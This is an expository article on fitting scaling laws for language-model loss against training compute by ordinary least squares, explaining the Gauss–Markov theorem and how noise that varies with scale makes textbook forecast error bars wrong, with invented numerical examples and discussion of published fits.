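# Forecasting frontier AI from least-squares scaling laws when the noise changes with scale

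## Scaling-law fits and what the Gauss–Markov theorem promises

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a machine-learning model's performance to its scale, measured by training computation, number of adjustable parameters or amount of training data. Researchers fit the formula to smaller training runs and use it to predict performance at a scale nobody has tried yet. They often fit a straight line on logarithmic axes using ordinary least squares (OLS), which minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances between the line and the data points, giving every run equal weight.

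The usual justification for OLS is the Gauss–Markov theorem. Under certain conditions on the noise, no other method in a particular class gives a less variable answer. One condition is that the noise has the same variance at every scale (homoscedasticity). Training runs that span several powers of ten in size may well have noise whose variance differs between scales (heteroscedasticity). To see how that affects forecasts of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, we first need to know what the theorem guarantees when all its conditions hold.

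### Compute, loss and the power law

Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models, a common approximation is C ≈ 6ND. Here N stands for the model's parameter count and D for the amount of training data, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Computing how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which brings the total to six.

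Loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next token. The model gives a probability to every possible token, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 per cent for the right token, and a loss of 2 corresponds to about 14 per cent.

A power law links the two by

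L = A·C^(−b)

with A and b positive constants. Multiplying compute by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, wherever on the curve one starts. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log A − b·log C

which is a straight line in log C with slope −b. A fit with the logarithm of compute on the horizontal axis is a log-linear fit. The vertical axis may carry log L, as here, or something without a logarithm, such as a benchmark score.

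This formula is used in AI forecasting because of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters at OpenAI. They reported that loss fell as compute to the power −0.050 over eight orders of magnitude, provided that each run split its compute well between model size and data. With that exponent, ten times the compute reduces the loss by 11 per cent. The plain power law cannot hold for ever, because it falls towards zero and natural language is never fully predictable. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this, although they saw no flattening in their own data.

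The second common formula adds a floor:

L = E + A·C^(−b)

Here E is the irreducible loss, the value that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. Researchers had fitted curves with such a floor before 2022, but the best-known version for language models comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a law in model size N and amount of data D, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. The one-variable version follows from this law, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out part of the derivation. Substituting D = C/(6N), differentiating with respect to N and setting the result to zero shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best amount of data as C^(α/(α+β)). With these values in the law, both shrinking terms fall as C^(−b), where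 b = αβ/(α+β). The published values α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 give b of about 0.15, and the published floor is E = 1.69.

That exponent is three times the one from 2020, but it applies only to the part of the loss above the floor, while the 2020 exponent applies to the whole loss. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) note in *(Mis)Fitting*, their survey of scaling-law research, that a later attempt to reproduce the 2022 fit failed to recover its published values.

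Adding a floor E to the formula makes log(L − E), rather than log L, a straight line in log C. But E is unknown, and an error in estimating it carries over into the forecast.

Developers extend these curves to settle the design of their largest models before training because, as Hoffmann and colleagues remark, they can typically train such models only once. In one of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models at nine compute budgets, up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. They then projected the best model size at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the budget of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and 192 times the largest of those budgets. Outside forecasters may also extend the curves to predict what a model will be able to do before anyone has built it.

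Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers, 45 of which fitted a power law. Most of those that reported the number of data points used fewer than 50, and some used as few as four. Taking logarithms and running a linear regression was very common. The survey found no agreement on over how many orders of magnitude a fitted law can safely be extrapolated.

### Fitting the line

Write x for log₁₀ C and y for log₁₀ L, and suppose there are n runs. OLS chooses the intercept a and slope m that minimise

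Σ (yᵢ − a − m·xᵢ)²

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero makes the residuals, the vertical misses, add up to zero. The line therefore passes through the point of averages (x̄, ȳ), and a = ȳ − m·x̄. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero, and substituting for a, gives

m = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Sxx, where Sxx = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

In an invented example, a forecaster has five runs that use 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP and wants to predict the loss at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred times the compute of the largest run.

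| Compute (FLOP) | Measured loss | x | y | Fitted line | Residual | Forecast weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.972 | 18 | 0.599 | 0.600 | −0.001 | −0.6 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.565 | 19 | 0.552 | 0.550 | +0.002 | −0.2 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.162 | 20 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.2 |
| 10²¹ | 2.805 | 21 | 0.448 | 0.450 | −0.002 | 0.6 |
| 10²² | 2.518 | 22 | 0.401 | 0.400 | +0.001 | 1.0 |

The averages are x̄ = 20 and ȳ = 0.5, and Sxx = 10. The slope is −0.05 and the intercept is 1.5, so the fitted law is L = 31.6·C^(−0.05). At x₀ = 24, the line predicts y = 0.300, which corresponds to a loss of 1.995.

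The last column shows the same forecast from another side. The height of the OLS line at x₀ is ȳ + m·(x₀ − x̄), and since m is itself a sum of multiples of the measured values, so is the forecast:

ŷ₀ = Σ hᵢ·yᵢ, with hᵢ = 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)/Sxx

The number hᵢ is run i's forecast weight. The weights depend only on the compute levels of the runs and the compute level being forecast, so they can be calculated before training anything. A method whose answer is a weighted sum of the measured values, with weights fixed in advance, is a linear estimator. "Linear" describes how the answer depends on the data, not whether the fitted curve is straight.

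### The theorem and why it holds

Legendre published least squares in 1805 as a recipe for fitting more equations than unknowns. According to the history in Hansen (2022), in *A Modern Gauss–Markov Theorem*, Gauss showed in 1823 that the case for it rests only on the averages and variances of the observations, and Markov's textbook of 1912 made the role of unbiasedness explicit. For a line through training runs the conditions are these:

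- The mean is linear. There are fixed numbers a and m such that the true average result at each scale is a + m·x.
- The errors, which are the departures of single runs from that true line, average zero at every scale. A learning rate that suits the large runs and hurts the small ones would break this.
- The errors all have the same finite variance, σ².
- The errors of different runs are uncorrelated. Several checkpoints from a single training run would be a doubtful case, since they share one random start and one ordering of the data.

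The compute values must also be fixed and not all equal. Under these conditions, OLS has the smallest variance of any linear and unbiased estimator, where unbiased means right on average whatever the true a and m are. This holds for the slope, the intercept, and the height of the line at any point, including one far outside the data.

A linear estimator of the forecast has the form Σ wᵢ·yᵢ. Its average value is a·Σwᵢ + m·Σwᵢxᵢ, which equals a + m·x₀ for every a and m only if the weights add up to 1 and Σwᵢxᵢ = x₀. Its variance is σ²·Σwᵢ², so the best estimator has the weights that meet those two requirements with the smallest sum of squares.

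We can write each weight as the OLS weight plus a difference, wᵢ = hᵢ + dᵢ. Both sets of weights meet the two requirements, so Σdᵢ = 0 and Σdᵢxᵢ = 0. The formula for the OLS weights is a straight-line function of xᵢ, so Σhᵢdᵢ = 0. The sum of squares Σwᵢ² therefore equals Σhᵢ² + Σdᵢ², which is smallest when every dᵢ is zero.

In the example, the squared OLS weights add up to 1.8. Drawing a line through only the smallest and largest runs gives them weights of −0.5 and 1.5 and ignores the three runs in between. That forecast is also linear and unbiased, but its squared weights add up to 2.5, so its variance is 39 per cent higher.

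Linearity of the mean and zero-mean errors make the forecast unbiased. The proof uses equal variances and uncorrelated errors only to reduce the forecast's variance to σ² times a sum of squared weights. If the variances differ, OLS stays unbiased, but the sum it minimises is no longer proportional to the forecast's variance. In 1935 Aitken extended the theorem to errors with any known pattern of variances and correlations, using a reweighted version of least squares in place of OLS.

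### What "best linear unbiased" leaves out

A biased estimator can have a lower average squared error than the best unbiased one. Suppose the forecaster in the example takes the slope from earlier work and uses the five runs only to set the height of the line. The variance of the forecast drops from 1.8σ² to 0.2σ², but the forecast is off by four times any error in the borrowed slope, because x₀ lies four units from the centre of the data. The average squared error falls only if the borrowed slope is within 0.32σ of the true one, which is about 0.0006 for noise of the size seen in the example. The two compute exponents that Kaplan and colleagues published, 0.050 for well-allocated compute and 0.057 for training at a fixed batch size, differ by more than ten times that amount. At this distance, using a slope from earlier work helps only if the forecaster already knows the exponent very well.

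The theorem also does not cover nonlinear estimators. Hoffmann and colleagues used one instead of OLS, minimising the Huber loss. This loss grows with the square of small misses but only in proportion to large ones, so a few bad runs cannot shift the curve far. When errors have heavy tails, meaning very large misses are not so rare, such methods can be much more precise than OLS.

Hansen argued in 2022 that the restriction to linear estimators was unnecessary and that OLS is best among all unbiased estimators. Pötscher and Preinerstorfer (2024), in *A Comment on: "A Modern Gauss–Markov Theorem"*, replied that his main theorem still implicitly imposes this restriction. It covers only estimators that are unbiased under every possible pattern of variances and correlations, and they proved that all such estimators are linear. If estimators only have to be unbiased when the errors are uncorrelated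 and have equal variances, some nonlinear ones qualify, and they beat OLS for some error distributions. Hansen's other theorems allow nonlinear estimators but require independent errors, which the classical theorem does not. Lei and Wooldridge (2022), in *What Estimators Are Unbiased For Linear Models?*, trace the confusion to unstated differences in which estimators are compared and which error distributions are allowed. These results give forecasters no guarantee beyond those of the classical theorem.

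The theorem's largest omission is evidence that the same line holds at larger scales, whichever estimator is used. Its first condition assumes that the true average at 10²⁴ FLOP lies on the same line as the five runs, and runs that stop at 10²² FLOP cannot confirm this. A good fit within the data is weak evidence for it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and found that it fits their full dataset well but predicts held-out larger runs worse and worse as the gap in compute widens.

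### Error bars that rest on one variance

A forecast also needs a margin of error, and the textbook margins start from the variance already derived. For the OLS line at x₀ it is σ²·Σhᵢ², and the sum works out to 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx. Since σ² is unknown, the usual estimate is s², the sum of squared residuals divided by n − 2, with two subtracted because the line has already used up two numbers' worth of the data. The standard error of the line at x₀, that is, the estimated standard deviation of its height there, is then

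s·√(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

In the example, s is 0.0018, or about 0.4 per cent of the loss. The standard error triples from 0.0008 at the centre of the data to 0.0024 at 10²⁴ FLOP.

A 95 per cent interval extends a multiple of the standard error either side of the forecast, and that multiple depends on the shape of the error distribution. The theorem doesn't involve this shape, since its proof uses only means, variances and correlations. If the errors are also independent and normal (bell-shaped), the forecast's error divided by its standard error follows Student's t distribution exactly, with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For five runs the multiplier is 3.18 rather than the familiar 1.96, because s is estimated poorly from three degrees of freedom. Without normal errors the interval is only approximate. The approximation is usually good with many runs of similar weight, since sums of many small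 independent errors tend towards a normal distribution. With only five runs, one of which supplies more than half the variance of the forecast, there is little reason to expect a good approximation.

The interval so far concerns the line, the average result over many imagined runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer will train one, and it will have noise of its own. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain that single new result, and it adds the new run's variance to that of the line:

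ŷ₀ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

In the example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the line runs from a loss of 1.96 to 2.03, and the prediction interval runs from 1.95 to 2.04. More small runs would make the confidence interval arbitrarily narrow, but they would not shrink the added 1 in the formula for the prediction interval or make a single run's error any closer to normal.

Both formulas assume a common variance when they take σ² outside the sum of squared weights, which treats the largest and smallest runs as equally noisy. They assume it again in s, which pools the residuals of all five runs into one figure. The prediction interval also assumes it in the 1 under the square root, which gives a run at 10²⁴ FLOP the same noise as runs a hundred to a million times smaller.

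## What unequal noise does to a least-squares forecast

Suppose the forecaster with five runs at 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP now wants to predict the loss at 10²⁵ FLOP, a thousand times the compute of the largest run, and no longer believes that the runs are equally noisy. The line and the fitting method stay the same, but each run has its own error variance σᵢ² instead of the common σ². The effect of unequal noise depends on how much of each run's error carries over into the forecast.

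### From one run's error to the forecast

A run's forecast weight, introduced above, adds its share in the average height of the line to its share in the slope multiplied by the distance to the target:

hᵢ = 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)/Sxx

If run i's measured value is off by ε and the others are exact, the forecast is off by hᵢ·ε. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Small-Scale Experiments* to work out which measurements a developer most needs to get right. Apart from the small constant 1/n, the size of the weight hᵢ grows with the run's distance from the centre of the data, so errors at the two ends do the most damage. In their example of four evenly spaced scales and a target one step beyond the last, the weights are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so even a large error at the second-smallest scale would not change the forecast.

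For the five runs and a target of 10²⁵ FLOP, x₀ − x̄ is 5 and Sxx is 10, so the weights from the smallest run to the largest are −0.8, −0.3, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. An error in the largest run shifts the forecast by 1.2 times the error, and an error in the smallest run shifts it by 0.8 times the error in the opposite direction. If the smallest run comes out too high, the fitted line slopes down more steeply and the forecast is too low.

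We measure errors in the natural logarithm of the loss because a small error is then roughly a fraction of the loss, so 0.04 means about 4 per cent. The compute axis stays in base-10 logarithms, and the forecast weights do not change. Consider two invented patterns of noise. In case A, the standard deviation of the error halves with every tenfold increase in compute, from 0.04 at the smallest run to 0.0025 at the largest. Case B has the same five noise levels in the opposite order, so the standard deviation doubles at each step, from 0.0025 to 0.04. We would have to measure the noise in real training runs to know which case they resemble.

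### The forecast stays unbiased if the line is right

OLS is unbiased even when the variances are unequal, as long as the true averages lie on a line and every run's error averages zero. Unequal noise is therefore no reason to expect a least-squares forecast to be too high or too low.

Poor tuning is easy to mistake for noise, but it can only raise the loss above the best the model could have reached. Tuning means choosing hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Lourie and colleagues tried random settings on language models of different sizes. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best attainable loss, and at 134 million parameters 28.1 per cent did. The same amount of searching will therefore tend to leave small models further from their best loss.

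Suppose this shortfall produces the errors in case A, so that the smallest run is too high by 0.04, the next by 0.02, and so on down to 0.0025. The weighted sum of these errors is −0.0295, so the forecast is about 3 per cent too low even though every measured loss is too high. This happens because part of the steep improvement from small to large runs comes from better tuning. A standard error does not cover this kind of error, since repeating the runs with the same tuning effort would reproduce it.

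### The forecast is no longer the best available

With unequal variances and uncorrelated errors, the variance of the forecast is

Σ hᵢ²·σᵢ²

and the OLS weights no longer make it as small as possible. Aitken's reweighted least squares is now the best linear unbiased method, but Hansen, in *Econometrics*, calls it infeasible because the variances it needs are unknown.

Unequal noise can make OLS much less precise. In case A, a line through only the two largest runs, which gives them weights of −3 and 4, produces a forecast with a standard deviation of 0.018, against 0.033 for OLS on all five runs. With equal noise, the two-run forecast would have more than nine times the variance of OLS. Including the three smaller runs makes the forecast worse in case A because OLS treats them as equal to runs that are far more precise.

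Something similar happens in case B, where the two smallest runs are the precise ones. A line through those two alone must be extrapolated six decades beyond them (a decade here is a factor of ten in compute), with weights of −6 and 7. If the true curve is exactly straight, as the theorem assumes, this forecast has a standard deviation of 0.038, compared with 0.050 for OLS on all five runs. In practice, a frontier forecast from two tiny runs would be unreliable, because even a slight bend in the true curve could cause a large error. Weighted least squares, which divides each squared residual by that run's error variance, does better still, with standard deviations of 0.011 in case A and 0.022 in case B.

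### The true variance in the two cases

The table shows how the OLS figures arise. Each contribution is a squared forecast weight times the variance of that run's error, in millionths.

| Compute (FLOP) | Forecast weight | Error s.d., case A | Contribution, case A | Error s.d., case B | Contribution, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | −0.8 | 0.04 | 1,024 | 0.0025 | 4 |
| 10¹⁹ | −0.3 | 0.02 | 36 | 0.005 | 2 |
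| 10²⁰ | 0.2 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 10²¹ | 0.7 | 0.005 | 12 | 0.02 | 196 |
| 10²² | 1.2 | 0.0025 | 9 | 0.04 | 2,304 |
| Total | | | 1,085 | | 2,510 |

Taking square roots of the total variances gives standard deviations of 0.033 in case A and 0.050 in case B. A single run accounts for more than nine-tenths of the variance in each case, the smallest run in A and the largest in B. Those two runs have the same noise, with a standard deviation of 0.04, but the largest run's weight is 1.5 times as large as the smallest run's. Because the weights are squared, the largest run contributes 2.25 times as much variance in B as the smallest does in A.

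### What the textbook formula reports

The forecaster does not see these totals. The textbook standard error is s·√(Σhᵢ²), and Σhᵢ² is 2.7 for this target. We still need the average value of s² when the noise is unequal.

Suppose that only run i has an error, of size ε. The fitted line moves towards it, and at that run's own compute level it moves by pᵢ·ε, where

pᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)²/Sxx

Run i's leverage, pᵢ, is the weight that the forecast weight formula gives the run when the target is placed at the run itself. An error of ε in run i leaves a residual of (1 − pᵢ)·ε at that run and small residuals at the others. The squares of all these residuals add up to (1 − pᵢ)·ε². If errors are uncorrelated across runs, the cross terms average zero, so the expected sum of squared residuals is Σ(1 − pᵢ)·σᵢ². A later version of Hansen's chapter, *Least Squares Regression*, derives the same result with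 matrices.

The leverages in the example are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Because they are symmetric about the centre of the data, the expected sum of squared residuals is still 0.00102 when the order of the noise levels is reversed. Dividing by n − 2 = 3 gives 0.00034 for s², and multiplying by 2.7 and taking the square root gives a textbook standard error of about 0.030 in both cases.

That is 8 per cent below the truth in case A and 40 per cent below it in case B. In the example's fitted law, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the log loss by 0.115. An error of 0.030 therefore means misjudging the new model's effective compute by a factor of 1.8, and an error of 0.050 by a factor of 2.7.

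The textbook standard error is too low for two reasons. First, s² averages only 0.00034, while the average of the five variances is 0.00043. The noisiest run sits at one end of the data, where it pulls the fitted line most strongly towards itself, and this removes 60 per cent of its error from the residual. If s² had matched the average variance, the reported standard error would have been 0.034. The low s² accounts for the whole shortfall in case A. Second, the formula applies the average variance to every run. This causes most of the shortfall in case B, where the forecast puts its greatest weight on the run whose variance is nearly four times the average.

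Adding runs fixes only one of these faults. If the forecaster trains many models at each of the same five scales, each run has little leverage and s² approaches the average variance. The textbook standard error is then 3 per cent too large in case A, which is harmless. In case B, the true standard error remains 48 per cent larger than the reported one however many runs there are. A nominal 95 per cent interval for the line then contains the true value only about 82 per cent of the time, if the forecast's error is close to normal, as it would be with so many runs.

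With five runs the reported standard error is also erratic, since s² depends mostly on one noisy run. In an extreme version of case B, the four smaller runs are perfect and only the largest has an error ε. The forecast is then off by 1.2ε and the textbook standard error is 0.6ε, so the forecast always misses by exactly two reported standard errors. A nominal 95 per cent interval would therefore never contain the true value if it used a multiplier of 1.96, and would always contain it if it used 3.18, the multiplier for three degrees of freedom.

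Recent scaling-law papers still assume that the noise has the same variance at every scale. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) fits the log loss of recommender models as a linear function of log model size and log data size, with independent normal errors of equal variance. In its experiments, training noise stayed fairly steady as model size varied, which the paper attributes to proper normalisation and regularisation as the models grow. If that holds for a given family of models, the textbook formula's assumption of equal variance is reasonable, but it has to be checked for each family. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) also assumes independent errors with equal variance when it derives the uncertainty of its fitted coefficients. It notes that the same expression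 is a large-sample approximation for curves that are not linear in their coefficients, such as those with an irreducible loss. That approximation also assumes equal variance, so using a more realistic curve does not remove the problem.

### Why noisy large runs do more harm

Cases A and B differ because a forecast lies to one side of the data. The forecast error has two parts: the error in the line's average height, and the error in its slope multiplied by the distance to the target. When the largest run comes out too high by chance, it raises the average and flattens the downward slope, and both push the forecast up. When the smallest run comes out too high, it raises the average but steepens the slope, so the two effects partly cancel. With equal variances, these effects balance across the runs, and errors in the average and the slope are uncorrelated. The textbook formula relies on this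 when it adds the variances of the two parts, so it omits a negative covariance in case A and a positive one in case B.

Econometrics textbooks usually discuss only the slope, and their guidance can mislead a forecaster. Farbmacher and Kögel (2015), in *Inference Problems under a Special Form of Heteroskedasticity*, show that in large samples the usual standard error of a slope is too large only if squared errors tend to be smaller for observations further from the mean of x. Cases A and B are alike by this test, because the noisiest run in each is two decades from the centre and the squared distance is the same on either side. In both cases, the textbook standard error of the slope is 0.0058 and the true one is 0.0083.

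The same reasoning applies to a forecast, with the squared forecast weight in place of the squared distance. The true variance Σhᵢ²σᵢ² equals n times the product of the average squared weight and the average variance, plus n times the covariance between the squared weights and the variances. Ignoring the shrinkage of s² in small samples, the textbook figure is too small when the noisy runs have large weights and too large when they have small weights. The forecaster knows the weights before training, so a rough idea of which runs are noisier is enough to tell whether the textbook figure is too small or too large.

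The textbook standard error can also be too large. If the noise peaks in the middle of the range, with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, the true standard error at 10²⁵ FLOP is 0.022 and the textbook one is about 0.042. Farbmacher and Kögel found a milder version of this in wage data on British twins, where the correct standard errors were around 15 per cent below the usual ones. In their simulations, a test that should wrongly reject a true hypothesis 5 per cent of the time did so only 0.1 per cent of the time when the pattern was strongest. A forecaster in that position would be too cautious. However, Farbmacher and Kögel regard noise that rises with x as the most common pattern, and it usually makes the reported error too small.

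The error can be larger or smaller depending on how the runs are spaced. *Least Squares Regression* analyzes a line forced through the origin, where x averages zero and the noise variance grows as the square of x. The true variance of the slope is then larger than the textbook estimate by a factor equal to the kurtosis of x, a measure of how much a few extreme values dominate its spread. For normally distributed x the factor is 3. For hourly wages in a large American survey it would be 30. Five evenly spaced runs have a kurtosis of 1.7, so even spacing limits the error. Dozens of cheap runs bunched together, with one or two expensive runs at far larger scales, would have a much higher kurtosis, and developers have a financial motive to collect data this way.

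### Nearer and farther targets

Changing the target affects the forecast weights and therefore the size of the mistake. The next table gives the standard errors for four targets, using the same five runs.

| Target (FLOP) | Decades beyond the largest run | Textbook | True, case A | True, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 1 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| 10²⁵ | 3 | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.050 |
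| 10²⁷ | 5 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.067 |

For a forecast one decade beyond the largest run, the weights from smallest run to largest are −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The largest run's weight is twice the smallest's in magnitude, so its noise variance counts four times as much towards the variance of the forecast. In case A the largest run is also the most precise, and the textbook standard error is about 17 per cent too large. In case B, where the large runs are noisy, the true standard error is 1.74 times the reported one. Noisy large runs therefore cause the greatest proportional understatement of error in short forecasts, which look safest.

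Two decades out, the textbook figure in case A is almost exactly right because two faults happen to cancel, so its accuracy there is not evidence that the noise is equal.

Five decades out, the weights are −1.2, −0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6. The largest run's weight is now only a third larger in magnitude than the smallest run's, so the two cases differ less than they do for nearer targets. The true standard error is 1.19 times the reported one in case A and 1.60 times in case B. At greater distances, error in the slope dominates the forecast error. The slope is equally uncertain in both cases, so both ratios approach 1.42. For very distant targets, the reported error is therefore too small by about the same factor whichever end of the data is noisy.

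All the standard errors still grow with distance from the data, as in the textbook account. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates this with synthetic runs, where the 90 per cent band around the forecast widens with logarithmic distance from the data. That band takes the irreducible loss and the power law as given. Lourie and colleagues had to estimate the irreducible loss as well. They fitted several curves to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four model sizes, from 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data but diverged farther out, because each forecast there is little more than an estimate of the irreducible loss, and those estimates varied widely between samples. A straight line in log loss has no such constant to estimate, so even the true standard errors in the table assume that the shape of the curve is known.

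## Choosing the quantity to regress

Cases A and B described noise in the logarithm of the loss. The same training runs would show a different noise pattern if the forecaster plotted another quantity against log compute, because taking a logarithm or subtracting a floor magnifies errors more at some scales than at others.

### Three vertical axes

The usual candidates are the loss itself, the log of the loss, and the log of the reducible loss, which is the loss minus the irreducible loss E. A curve from real runs makes the comparison concrete. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained language models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens for OpenEuroLLM, a European project that develops language models. For runs that split their compute well between model size and data, they obtained

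L = 1.030 + 60.894·C^(−0.084)

Suppose the average losses of the forecaster's five runs, still at 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, lie on this curve. The target is again 10²⁵ FLOP, where the curve gives a loss of 1.514. The largest OpenEuroLLM runs used at most about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so 1.514 is an illustration here and would be a bold forecast.

On this curve, only the log of the reducible loss is linear in log compute, falling by 0.193 per decade of compute. Log loss falls by 0.120 over the first decade of the data and by 0.093 over the last, while the loss itself falls by 0.33 and then by 0.18. A straight line fitted to either log loss or loss therefore mispredicts the loss at 10²⁵ FLOP, even without noise. The line fitted to the five exact log losses gives a loss of 1.36, and the line fitted to the five exact losses gives 1.09.

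The Gauss–Markov theorem assumes a linear mean and equal variance. The log of reducible loss has a linear mean if the forecaster knows the irreducible loss E, but equal variance may hold for a different transformation of the loss.

### How a logarithm changes the noise

Suppose that the average loss at some scale is L and that one run comes out at L + δ, where δ is small. The slope of ln z is 1/z, so to first order

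ln(L + δ) ≈ ln L + δ/L

ln(L + δ − E) ≈ ln(L − E) + δ/(L − E)

If the error δ has standard deviation τ, its standard deviation is τ/L in log loss and τ/(L − E) in log reducible loss. Subtracting the floor E reduces the loss but not the error, so the error is a larger fraction of what remains.

The table applies this to the OpenEuroLLM curve with an invented noise of τ = 0.01 at every scale. The last column concerns an error in E, discussed below.

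| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Reducible loss | Noise s.d. in log loss | Noise s.d. in log reducible loss | 0.087 as a share of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.903 | 1.873 | 0.0034 | 0.0053 | 5% |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.574 | 1.544 | 0.0039 | 0.0065 | 6% |
| 10²⁰ | 2.302 | 1.272 | 0.0043 | 0.0079 | 7% |
| 10²¹ | 2.079 | 1.049 | 0.0048 | 0.0095 | 8% |
| 10²² | 1.894 | 0.864 | 0.0053 | 0.0116 | 10% |
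| 10²⁵ | 1.514 | 0.484 | 0.0066 | 0.0207 | 18% |

When the noise in the loss has a constant standard deviation, the standard deviation of log loss grows by a factor of 1.5 from the smallest run to the largest, and that of log reducible loss grows by a factor of 2.2. Reducible loss falls as C^(−b), so the noise in its log grows as C^b, here by 21 per cent per decade of compute. This is a mild form of case B, with the noisiest run at the largest scale. For the OLS forecast of log reducible loss at 10²⁵ FLOP, the true standard error is 0.016, while the textbook formula gives about 0.014, or 16 per cent less.

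The pattern reverses if the noise is a fixed percentage of the reducible loss. The noise is then constant in log reducible loss and shrinks with scale on the other two axes.

If the noise is constant in the loss and the true curve has a floor, none of the three axes meets both conditions of the Gauss–Markov theorem, because the mean is linear in log reducible loss while the variance is constant in the loss. A forecaster can instead fit the whole curve, including the floor E, and measure the residuals on whichever axis has constant variance. Lourie and colleagues minimised squared residuals in the loss, so a residual of 0.01 counted the same at every scale. Ajroldi and colleagues minimised a Huber loss on the residuals in log loss, so an error of 1 per cent counted the same at every scale. Neither procedure subtracts E from a noisy measurement before taking a logarithm. However, both are nonlinear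 in E and b, so the theorem does not apply to them.

### An uncertain floor

Ajroldi and colleagues give E = 1.03 with a standard error of 0.087, which they obtained by refitting the curve to 1,000 random resamples of their training runs. An error of that size is 5 per cent of the reducible loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 18 per cent at 10²⁵.

Unlike noise, an error in E shifts the reducible loss of every run in the same direction, and refitting the line partly compensates for it. Suppose the forecaster subtracts 1.117 instead of 1.030 from the five exact losses. The fitted exponent rises from 0.084 to 0.090, and the forecast of reducible loss at 10²⁵ FLOP falls by 14 per cent. That fall offsets most of the excess in the floor when the floor is added back, so the forecast of total loss rises only from 1.514 to 1.535. The forecast is therefore too high by about a quarter of the error in E. That share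 would be about a tenth one decade of compute beyond the largest run, and more than a third five decades beyond it. With unlimited compute, the forecast equals E and contains the whole error.

This compensation also makes E hard to estimate from small runs. With E set to 1.117, the refitted curve still passes within 0.005 (0.2 per cent) of all five losses, a difference that noise of 0.01 in each run would hide. Even at 10²² FLOP, 46 per cent of the loss is reducible, so the runs end well before the curve flattens enough to give a good estimate of E.

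Two fits to the same OpenEuroLLM runs show the trade-off in real data. Using the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, Ajroldi and colleagues found a floor of E = 1.418, with a standard error of 0.25, and their coefficients imply an exponent of about 0.133 for well-allocated compute. The curve used above comes from a formula that lets model size and data interact. Its exponent is 0.084, and its floor is lower by 0.39, more than four times the standard error of 0.087. Each standard error is calculated as if its formula were correct, so neither includes the uncertainty about which formula is right.

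Lourie and colleagues found the same problem in their repeated fits of a single formula, and they consider estimates of the floor unreliable until the loss begins to level off. The problem affected their comparison of two designs for the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, which differ in whether each block rescales its signals before or after its main computation. The design that rescales afterwards appeared to win eventually, at scales beyond any they had tested, when each design had its own floor, but the one that rescales first stayed ahead when both shared a floor. The two sets of curves predicted the held-out larger models about equally well, so that test could not show which set was right.

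Borrowing a floor from earlier work is also risky, because the floor depends on the text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Measuring loss per character, as Lourie and colleagues did, removes the dependence on the tokenizer but not on the text.

### The average of a logarithm

A forecast made in logarithms must be converted back into a loss or some other outcome, and unequal variance can bias this conversion. OLS on log outcomes is unbiased for the average of the log, which is lower than the log of the average whenever outcomes vary. Suppose small runs score 80 or 125 with equal chance, and large runs score 50 or 200 with equal chance. The average log corresponds to a score of 100 in both groups, so a line fitted in logs is flat. But the average score rises from 102.5 to 125, only because the spread is larger.

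Santos Silva and Tenreyro (2006), in *The Log of Gravity*, showed what this does to a fitted power law. Their example was the gravity equation of economics, which relates the trade between two countries to the size of their economies and the distance between them. They wrote the outcome as

y = exp(a + m·x)·η

where η is a random factor that averages 1 at every x. Taking logarithms gives ln y = a + m·x + ln η. OLS then recovers m only if the average of ln η is the same at every x, and that average depends on the spread of η as well as on its mean. If η is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm is normal, and has variance σ², the average of ln η is −½·ln(1 + σ²). When σ² changes with x, this term tilts the fitted line, and collecting more data does not remove the tilt.

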